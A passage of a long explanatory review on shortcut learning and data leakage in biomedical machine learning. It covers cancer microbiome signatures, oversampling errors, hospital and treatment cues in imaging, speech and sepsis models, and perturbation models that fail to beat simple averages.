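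More than a dozen other studies had used the data. One, published in *Nature Communications* in 2022, predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from the normalised values. The researchers re-analysed their data with updated methods, could not reproduce their results and retracted the paper (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, *Retraction Note*, 2025). *iMeta* attached an *Expression of Concern* (2024) to another study, on adrenocortical carcinoma, whose researchers had agreed to re-analyse their data.

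Ge and colleagues have since extended the recount to all 5,734 whole-genome samples in the atlas, covering 25 cancers. Half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. As doctors would expect, they found HPV in cervical tumours. Fifty of 64 had more than 1,000 reads from some strain, compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples from the same dataset. The method can therefore detect a real cancer microbe when it is abundant. But they found no evidence of a distinct community of microbes in any of the cancers.

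A test on other patients was still needed, because every analysis of the atlas uses data from the same hospitals. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues studied 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer, whose tumours Genomics England had sequenced in a national project. Differences between the project's centres were small enough that the researchers did not need to correct for them. The models, each built to identify one type of cancer, had a fairly high median AUC of 0.85, but only 18% of the tumours that a typical model identified as its type were actually of that type.

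Both figures can be true because each cancer is a small part of the whole. If a cancer makes up a fraction p of the samples, and a model catches a fraction s of its cases and correctly clears a fraction t of the others, the proportion of its positive answers that are right is

sp / [sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)].

The median model had s = 0.67 and t = 0.85. For a cancer that makes up 5% of samples, the formula gives 0.19.

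Only the colorectal model did significantly better than always predicting "no", and 95% of its positive predictions were correct. The researchers also found distinctive colorectal microbes in two other collections, including Ge and colleagues' recount, which is unsurprising because the bowel is full of bacteria. A model can use these bacteria to tell that a tumour came from the bowel even if they have nothing to do with the cancer.

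The dispute has narrowed but not ended. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared the two sides' updated microbe tables for the atlas. For about 20 of 24 cancers, the microbes in one table were more similar to those for the same cancer in the other table than to those for different cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological and not artifacts of processing. The agreement is evidence against an error found only in one side's software. But the two tables share 1,808 of 2,327 samples, so contaminants that entered the samples at the hospitals would appear in both. The tables were also poor at identifying patients with known *H. pylori* infections.

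### Copying rare cases before the split

Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer also criticized the original models for oversampling rare cancers. To balance these cancers against the rest, the training procedure repeated their samples, up to 230 times for adrenocortical carcinoma. This gives any artifact in those samples extra weight. Oversampling causes leakage only if researchers make the copies before dividing the data into training and test sets.

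Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues found this mistake in research on premature birth (*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, 2021). Many studies had reported near-perfect predictions from a public set of 300 recordings of the womb's electrical activity. Only 38 of the recordings came from pregnancies that ended in premature birth.

To estimate how much this mistake can inflate accuracy, suppose that the recordings are pure noise and that a model gives each test recording the label of the most similar training recording. Balancing the groups takes about seven copies of each premature case. If a random 30% of the enlarged set then goes into the test set, the chance that a premature test case has no copy in the training set is 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%, so the model labels nearly all of these cases correctly by matching them to their copies. For a full-term test case, the most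 similar training recording is effectively random. About 83% of the distinct training recordings are full-term, so the model labels about 83% of full-term cases correctly.

| Order of steps | Premature cases right | Full-term cases right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, then split | nearly 100% | 83% | 91% |
| Split, then copy within the training set | 13% | 87% | 50% |

Many of the real studies used a subtler method that creates artificial cases by blending similar real ones. If researchers do this before separating the training and test sets, a training case can be partly made from a test case. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* (2022) likewise reports that studies that made this mistake generally overestimated how well their models would work on new patients.

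## Medical models that read the hospital or the doctor's decisions

Hospitals supplied different mixes of cancers to The Cancer Genome Atlas, so a model could partly infer a tumour's type from traces of the hospital in the data. Chest X-rays, voice recordings and retinal photographs can also carry such *source cues*, signs of where, when or with what equipment someone collected the data. Medical data also contain *care-process cues*, signs of what doctors and nurses have already done for the patient, such as a drainage tube in the chest or a blood test in the middle of the night.

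A source cue usually stops predicting the diagnosis at a new hospital, so testing the model there can expose it. A care-process cue may predict well everywhere, because doctors in most hospitals respond to an illness in much the same way. But it appears only once somebody suspects the illness or is treating it, which is too late for a model meant to give the first warning.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

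Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept all of a patient's X-rays on one side of the split, and used X-rays from a third source, Indiana University's patient network, only for testing. The AUCs were:

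| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals barely changed the AUC within either one, but the pooled AUC rose to 0.931. The likely reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A network can greatly raise its pooled AUC by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Ranking by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

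The network had still learned something about pneumonia, but the pooled test overstated its ability. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, the highest of the three models there, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of token differed between hospitals. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers suspect the cause is subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress the images.

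To test whether the networks used this, the group built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The fourth column of the table gives the AUC of a model whose only input is the hospital, calculated as it was for the yes-or-no rule based on *Hepandensovirus*.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Network, pooled test | Hospital alone, calculated | Network, Indiana |
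|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |

The pooled score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, but the Indiana score did not. The Indiana score appears to have fallen, but 39 cases are too few to be sure how much. The experiment changed only the link between hospital and diagnosis, so it is much stronger evidence that the networks used the shortcut than the 99.95% figure, which shows only that they could have.

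Using X-rays from only one hospital would not have removed clues about where each image was taken. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart every time. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The emergency department's images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

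Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from labelling. The software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted a case as positive when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. A network trained on the pooled data therefore learned a mixture of disease, patient type and reporting style.

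### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In the pneumonia data, each hospital had both ill and well patients, but many early COVID-19 datasets took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. A model that recognised the collection would score an AUC of 1.0 on such a dataset without detecting any sign of the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset whose COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays came from different sources. The positives were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. A second dataset seemed safer because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region of Spain, though still from separate collections. Networks trained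 on either dataset did well on held-out X-rays from that dataset. But those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second (a fall in AUC from 1.0 to 0.75, for example, would be a loss of half). Networks trained on the Spanish data also did poorly on the first dataset.

These were reconstructions, not the published models. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers usually share instructions for building a model instead of the trained model. The group therefore built hundreds of variants of a typical design. Changing the design made little difference, which makes it more likely that the result applies to the published models.

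A network might also fail on new data because the new task is harder. X-rays that appear in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish patients had tested positive by PCR or antibody test and may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and the gap between internal and external scores remained.

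The group got its most direct evidence by editing the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log odds) and cut the odds for the positive one by a factor of about 280. As a control, the group swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top of the frame, where they usually appeared in positive ones, multiplied its odds by about 700.

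Even a good score on the external dataset would not have ruled out shortcuts. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, could still do so on that dataset. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it as a shortcut in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. The loss of half that performance on external data supports this quite well, but the rest of the argument shows only that shortcuts that work on both datasets were available.

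Research since DeGrave and colleagues' 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* has found cues to an X-ray's source that are even harder to see than a marker. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks that are each built to find one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a detector can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those collections could still contain shortcuts that the detectors weren't built to find.

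A model's performance can vary even within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the institution where they had trained it. The AUC was 0.76 on the original set and 0.67 on the other, which covered a longer period of the pandemic. The drop alone does not show that the model used a shortcut, since the patients and the disease may also have changed.

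### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

Speech can reveal Alzheimer's disease because people with it tend to have trouble finding words. The Pitt corpus, the most widely used collection for training detectors, contains recordings of patients and healthy older people describing a drawing of children stealing cookies. One earlier model reached 94.2% accuracy on the original recordings. Models trained on cleaned-up versions from two research competitions usually scored between 73% and 79%.

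Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, investigated the difference by removing the speech. They extracted the silent stretches of each recording, joined them together and trained a network on the first 35 seconds. They did the same with Mandarin recordings of the same task from a hospital in Shanghai, then repeated both experiments after removing steady background noise and equalising the volume.

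| Part of the recording used | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

On the original Pitt recordings, silence predicted the diagnosis better than speech did, probably because speech partly covers the background noise. Cleaning the recordings removed most of this advantage but hardly affected the Mandarin results, which suggests that it left genuine signs of the disease intact. About 59% of the full Mandarin set came from healthy people, so the results for silence there are no better than always answering "healthy".

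Liu and colleagues also trained a network only on the participants' voices, then had it diagnose each participant from the *interviewer's* voice. It was right 83.1% of the time on the Pitt recordings and 64.1% on the Mandarin ones. An interviewer may speak differently to someone who is struggling, and this kind of care-process cue could explain a small effect. It is less likely to explain the Pitt result, because the network had never heard an interviewer during training. Noise shared by the recordings of both voices is a simpler explanation.

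When the group wrote, 543 papers had cited the dataset. Not all of them were necessarily wrong, because studies that used only transcripts or the cleaned recordings would have avoided most of the problem. The 82% score on the cleaned recordings is still useful and well above chance, so a network can apparently detect Alzheimer's disease from speech, but the shortcut had raised the score to nearly perfect.

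### A perfect score for autism

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, trained models to screen for autism using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They studied 479 autistic children and adolescents and 479 others of the same ages and sexes, all from Severance Hospital in Seoul. On held-out participants, the AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all a perfect 1.00. The score stayed at 1.00 when they trained on different proportions of the data, and even for the four-year-olds.

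The study's weakness is that the hospital obtained the two groups' photographs differently. The researchers recruited the autistic participants through the psychiatry department between April and October 2022. The comparison photographs came from the eye department's files, which ran from December 2007 to February 2023. Any change in camera, lighting or file processing over those 15 years could therefore separate the groups. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience* describes how a change of camera affects screening for diabetic eye disease. A model trained on a public dataset from a camera that covers 60 degrees of the retina loses accuracy on another public dataset from a camera that covers 45.

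The image files differed visibly in at least one way, since most of the comparison photographs had panels showing the patient's age, sex and examination date. Kim and colleagues removed the panels by cropping 10% from the top and bottom of every image. Cropping would not remove any differences in colour, focus or compression, which would affect the whole picture.

The researchers also blacked out the parts of each photograph that were least important according to a heat map. The AUC was still 1.00 when only 10% of the image remained, around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They connect this with earlier reports of thinner nerve fibres in autistic people. But a difference between cameras could also be detectable in that remaining 10%, just as most small regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

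The study contains a partial check on this explanation. The researchers also trained networks to tell severe autism from milder autism, using only the autistic participants. Their photographs all came from the 2022 recruitment, so the groups being compared no longer came from different files. The AUC was 0.74 for one measure of severity and 0.44, worse than guessing, for another. This drop is what one would expect if the perfect score came from the camera, but it does not prove that, because severity is harder to classify and there were fewer photographs.

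Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using data from a single centre may limit how widely their findings apply, but argue that it let them control variation in photographic settings. That would be true only if both groups had been photographed under the same settings. A more convincing test would be to photograph autistic children and a comparison group with the same camera in the same months, with the operator unaware of the diagnosis. Clinicians also diagnose autism from behaviour and do not always agree, so a model that matches every diagnosis deserves more suspicion than one that matches 85%.

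The idea still appears in the press. Smithsonian magazine's *This high schooler developed an AI tool to diagnose autism and ADHD* describes retinal models as able to make diagnoses because they combine patterns too subtle for people to recognise. The same sensitivity lets a network identify the camera that took an image.

### Chest drains and the timing of blood tests

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The patient then has more X-rays so that staff can check the drain, and the radiologist's reports still mention the pneumothorax. A dataset built from such reports will contain many images labelled "collapsed lung" from patients already treated for it.

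Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, compared how well a network detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with and without a chest drain, the tube used to treat it, in the NIH's public X-rays. A radiologist marked which of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The lower figure is the relevant one for an emergency department, where the model would be used to find untreated collapsed lungs. The drain may not account for the whole difference, because patients who need one often have a larger and more visible collapse.

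A test at another hospital might not reveal this problem, because drains appear in treated patients there too. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners. Staff use them for patients who are too ill to move, so a network could learn to treat a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia. They warn that such models may work well at new hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

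Health records contain signs of how doctors and hospitals deliver care, even without images. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, an order for the test, whatever its result, was associated with whether the patient would be alive three years later. For 118 of the 174 tests where the researchers could compare timing with results, the time of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

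The time of a test is a real predictor rather than an error in the data, because doctors order tests for reasons. A blood count on a weekday morning may be part of a check-up, while the same test at three in the morning usually means that someone is worried. The time therefore gives a model information about the doctor's concern, which may rest on things missing from the record, such as how the patient looked. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should model the process that produced a health record instead of treating the record as a direct description of the patient's body.

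### A sepsis alarm that follows the doctor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had published a substantial test of it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 7% of them. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552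 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

Epic replied that the study had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Changing the alert threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds.

Part of the disagreement over accuracy is about when to stop counting a model's scores. A model that recalculates a patient's risk throughout a stay produces many scores. If researchers include scores from after doctors have begun to act, the model's predictions can be based on the doctors' own decisions. According to the health news site STAT, the original model's inputs included whether doctors had ordered antibiotics.

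Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 90 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900, and they order a blood culture for all 180. Suppose also that a model's score rises only when the order appears in the record.

| When the score is taken | Sepsis patients flagged | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the orders | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the orders | 90 | 90 | 0.90 |

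The AUC of 0.90 is accurate, and it might hold at any hospital whose doctors work the same way. But the model flags only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. It misses only the ten patients whom the doctors overlooked.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, measured the effect on the real model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays, about 5% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had shown suspicion of sepsis, for instance by ordering a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing.

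The model added very little when a warning would have been useful. This does not prove that it merely copied the doctors' orders, because any model would perform somewhat worse earlier on, when patients show fewer signs of illness.

STAT reported that Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training can help with source cues, since the model no longer has to adjust to another hospital's practices. It does not by itself remove care-process cues, because a locally trained model can still learn to follow the local doctors' decisions. Any revised version needs a test that uses only data recorded before treatment.

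### When the cues are legitimate

Whether relying on a cue is a fault depends on what the model is for. A hospital that uses software to assign billing codes after patients go home has good reason to let it use chest drains, antibiotic orders and test times. The codes should reflect what the staff diagnosed and treated, and the record of their actions is the best evidence of that, while no patient's treatment depends on having the codes early.

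Source cues can also help with planning at one site. If inpatients with portable X-rays have more pneumonia than emergency patients, a radiology department could reasonably read the inpatient images sooner or assign more staff to them. Giving the model the department's name directly would be better than letting it infer the name from a scanner's contrast, because staff could then see what the model relies on and notice when it stops applying. A new scanner or a change in who gets scanned could suddenly make the cue unreliable.

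The same cue can be harmful in a slightly different task. If a model that sorts a queue of X-rays for collapsed lung relies on chest drains, it will put patients who have already been treated ahead of those who haven't.

Many cues fall between these cases. In the Diagnostic Imaging article *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave gave the example of a system that judges from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. DeGrave called the inference "not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the finding to be based on signs of disease in the image. The doctor already knows the patient's age and may count it twice, once directly and once through the model's answer.

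### Foundation models and remedies

Many newer medical systems begin with a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from huge numbers of images and that other researchers then adapt to particular tasks. In pathology, where the images are microscope slides of tissue, training on images from more hospitals has not reliably reduced the hospital's influence on these models.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested whether ten public models represented slides as similar because they showed the same kind of tissue or cancer, or because they came from the same medical centre. All ten strongly encoded the centre, and biology outweighed it in only one, by a small margin. When cancer classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with slides of another cancer from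 the same centre, which is evidence that they used the information about the centre.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 centres in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. Every model had some weakness of this kind, but the degree varied widely. Choosing a more robust model and correcting its output for the centre considerably reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them.

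Other technical remedies have a mixed record. Some training methods give extra weight to groups in which the shortcut fails, or penalise a network for relying on features that vary between hospitals. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite growing evidence that these methods' gains do not necessarily last under real changes in the data. Their own method compares the image regions that three networks use: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise a suspected shortcut such as the patient's sex. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions improved accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. They tested the method on sex but not on hospital or scanner, and a cue spread over the whole image would be harder to suppress.

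No training method can fix a dataset in which every positive X-ray comes from one collection and every negative one from another. Forcing the network to ignore the collection also forces it to ignore the diagnosis, because the two match exactly in those data. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this rules out a popular family of methods for adapting networks to new hospitals.

Better data collection has the strongest support. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians should help identify likely confounders. Balancing cases helped in the pneumonia experiment, where the internal and external scores were almost equal (0.739 and 0.732) when both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. But balancing works only for the links that researchers know about. Equal rates at two hospitals would not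 stop a network from using the difference between an inpatient ward and an emergency department.

Automated checks can help find such differences before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that summarises a large dataset and picks out images for people to inspect. The tool might have flagged Mount Sinai's reversed images much sooner. The Alzheimer's study suggests an even easier check for recordings, which is to train a model on the parts that should contain no information.

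None of these remedies deals with care-process cues, because balanced data from well-run hospitals still contain drains and test orders. To address those cues, researchers have to decide when the model would be used, remove everything recorded after that point, and report results separately for patients who have not yet been treated.

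## Gene-perturbation models that matched a simple average

Testing a model on a hospital or molecule missing from its training data often exposes a shortcut. Biologists who predict the effects of switching genes off or on also test their models on perturbations missing from the training data. But cells tend to react similarly whichever gene they disturb, so a model can score well on a new gene by predicting the average reaction to all the others.

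### What the models predict

Cells copy active genes into RNA, and biologists measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting the copies. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they perturb a chosen gene, turning it down or up with versions of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and then count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell. The response to a perturbation is the difference in average expression between perturbed cells and unperturbed control cells.

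Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Researchers could use a model that predicted the responses to choose which experiments to run. Two neural networks, GEARS and scGPT, feature in most of the debate. GEARS uses a public catalogue of gene functions to relate untested genes to tested ones. scGPT is a foundation model trained on the expression profiles of millions of cells and then adapted to perturbations.

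A common score, called Pearson delta, is the correlation

r = corr(ŷ − c, y − c),

where y is the measured expression after a perturbation, ŷ is the prediction and c is the average expression of the control cells. The correlation runs across all the measured genes.

Suppose that an experiment measures five genes, and that a model always predicts the average response from its training data. The test set contains two new perturbations, A and B:

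| Change in expression | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for both A and B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| True response to A | 5 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −3 |
| True response to B | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| A minus the average | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B minus the average | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The same prediction has a correlation of 0.86 with the true responses to both A and B, even though the effects specific to A and B are exact opposites.

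In general, let s be the shared response and d the part specific to one perturbation. If both average zero across the measured genes and are uncorrelated with each other, predicting s gives

r = √[|s|² / (|s|² + |d|²)],

where |s|² is the sum of the squared changes. Here that is √(40/54). The score depends only on how large the shared response is compared with the specific one. A model that has partly learned d can even score lower than the average, if its guesses about d also contain enough errors.

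A simple average also matched or beat deep learning models on real data. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, tested GEARS and scGPT on three datasets. The mean expression of the perturbed training cells beat GEARS by 0.07 and scGPT by 0.10 in Pearson delta. On the 20 most affected genes, neither network differed significantly from the mean. The Pfizer researchers also tested whether each prediction could be matched to its own perturbation. The mean scored at chance on this test because it predicts the same expression for every perturbation.

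Wong and colleagues found a separate error in a popular version of one dataset, which labelled some perturbed cells as controls. Such an error changes c and therefore every delta score.

### Seven networks and four simple rules

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven networks against deliberately crude rules. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), and the other two were GEARS and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the team added a linear step that turned their output into expression values.

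The first test used a dataset in which other researchers had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and the team tested them on the other 62 pairs, using five random divisions. The error was the straight-line distance between predicted and measured expression for the 1,000 most active genes. One baseline always predicted no change from the control cells. The other added the effects of the two single perturbations:

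ŷ(A+B) = y(A) + y(B) − c.

Neither rule used any data on pairs, but every network had a substantially larger error than the additive rule. Using Pearson delta or other sets of genes gave the same overall result.

Adding the effects works well because genes mostly act additively in these data. Only 5,035 of 124,000 measured values differed significantly from the sum. A complex model would be most useful for predicting these interactions, yet no network found them better than the no-change rule did. That rule can find interactions because its predictions differ from the additive ones wherever the single effects are large. It is right when two perturbations together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and most of the interactions were of this kind. The networks also mostly predicted this kind. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were seldom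 right when they did.

The second test covered single genes that were new to the models, in three datasets from K562 and from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. CPA was left out because it cannot handle unseen genes, and scFoundation because the datasets lacked most of the genes it requires. One baseline was the mean of the training perturbations. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y holds the expression values, G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, W links the two and b is the mean. No network consistently beat either baseline.

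The team then replaced G or P in the linear model with the networks' internal representations of genes. This model did as well as scGPT and GEARS or better, so the networks' more complex components added no measurable benefit. Only a linear model whose P came from perturbations measured in the other cell line consistently beat all the other approaches. Data on perturbed cells clearly helped, while data on unperturbed cells had helped only a little.

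Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' makers to check the code, so a simple mistake in running the models is less likely. They also explain how earlier papers could have reported success. For example, the linear model in scGPT's original comparison appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene, which made it much easier to beat than the mean. Their study covers only four datasets, which they chose because the papers introducing GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them.

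### Removing the shared response

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, measured how much of each response is common to all perturbations. They took the cosine of the angle between each perturbation's response and the average response. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The cosine averaged 0.41 over ten datasets. The average was 0.32 for a K562 screen covering most of the genome, 0.50 for the gene-pair dataset and 0.76 for the popular Adamson dataset.

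These figures are close to the Pearson delta that the average response would score. Cosine similarity equals Pearson correlation when the changes average zero across genes. A model could therefore score roughly 0.76 on the Adamson data without any information about which gene the experimenters had perturbed.

Part of the shared response comes from how researchers chose the genes. The Adamson experiment targeted genes involved in a single process, maintaining the compartment where cells fold many of their proteins, so similar responses were likely. Another part is a real biological effect. In RPE1 cells, many perturbations damage the chromosomes, and the cells stop dividing. About 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting-and-growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of controls. The difference was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack p53, a protein that helps to trigger this arrest.

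The group tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on unseen single genes, and the average response beat all three in Pearson delta on every dataset. Across the ten datasets, the networks' scores correlated strongly with the cosine measure (0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT). Networks that mainly predict the shared response would show this pattern, though ten datasets are few and may differ in other ways. In a more direct test, the group removed RPE1 cells until the perturbed cells and controls had similar proportions in each phase of cell division, and the scores fell significantly.

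*Systema* removes the shared response from the score by replacing c with the average of all the perturbations. In the five-gene example, this leaves only the last two rows of the table. With this change, all the methods scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT slightly ahead, and the scores no longer closely followed the cosine measure.

Some real skill remained. scGPT was especially good at predicting the effects of disrupting the cell's protein-making machinery, which are strong and consistent. It could also partly distinguish perturbations that destabilise chromosomes from those that do not (AUC 0.73), while the other methods were close to chance. Viñas Torné and colleagues caution that their revised score works poorly for weak perturbations, where much of what is left after removing the shared response may be measurement noise, which no model could predict.

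### When a repeat experiment loses to the average

In the main reply to the critics, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) argue that because of this noise, many metrics cannot distinguish good predictions from poor ones. They test each metric with a negative control, such as the mean, and a positive control that stands in for a nearly ideal prediction. A metric that cannot separate the two controls cannot be used to judge predictions that fall between them.

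A simplified calculation shows how squared error can fail this test. Suppose an experiment measures 1,000 genes, each with random noise of variance 1, and a perturbation has a specific effect of size 3 on 20 of them. One prediction is the noise-free shared response. The other is a repeat of the experiment, which captures the specific effect but has its own noise.

| Prediction | Squared error, all 1,000 genes | Squared error, the 20 affected genes |
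|---|---|---|
| Shared response | 1,000 + 20 × 9 = 1,180 | 20 + 20 × 9 = 200 |
| Repeat of the experiment | 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 | 2 × 20 = 40 |

The real experiment has a larger error than a prediction that ignores the perturbation when error is measured over all the genes, but a much smaller one when only the affected genes are counted. Training a network to minimise error over all the genes also encourages it to predict something close to the average for every perturbation. *Diversity by Design* (2025) calls this mode collapse, and reports that giving more weight to the affected genes during training improves the predictions.

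Miller and colleagues examined 13 metrics on 14 datasets. Squared error and ordinary Pearson delta were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently better calibrated. On the well-calibrated metrics, the deep models beat the mean, control and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive rule for pairs of perturbations.

This is a serious objection to treating a tie in squared error as proof that a network has learned nothing. But it doesn't vindicate the original claims, which rested largely on the metrics that Miller and colleagues now reject. Beating the mean on a rank-based metric is also easy, since the mean cannot rank perturbations at all. And a metric that weights the affected genes hardly penalises a model for predicting changes in genes that did not respond.

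Ahlmann-Eltze has since moved somewhat closer to the other side's view. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, cites both *Systema* and the reply and says that "the jury is still out".

### The 2026 comparisons

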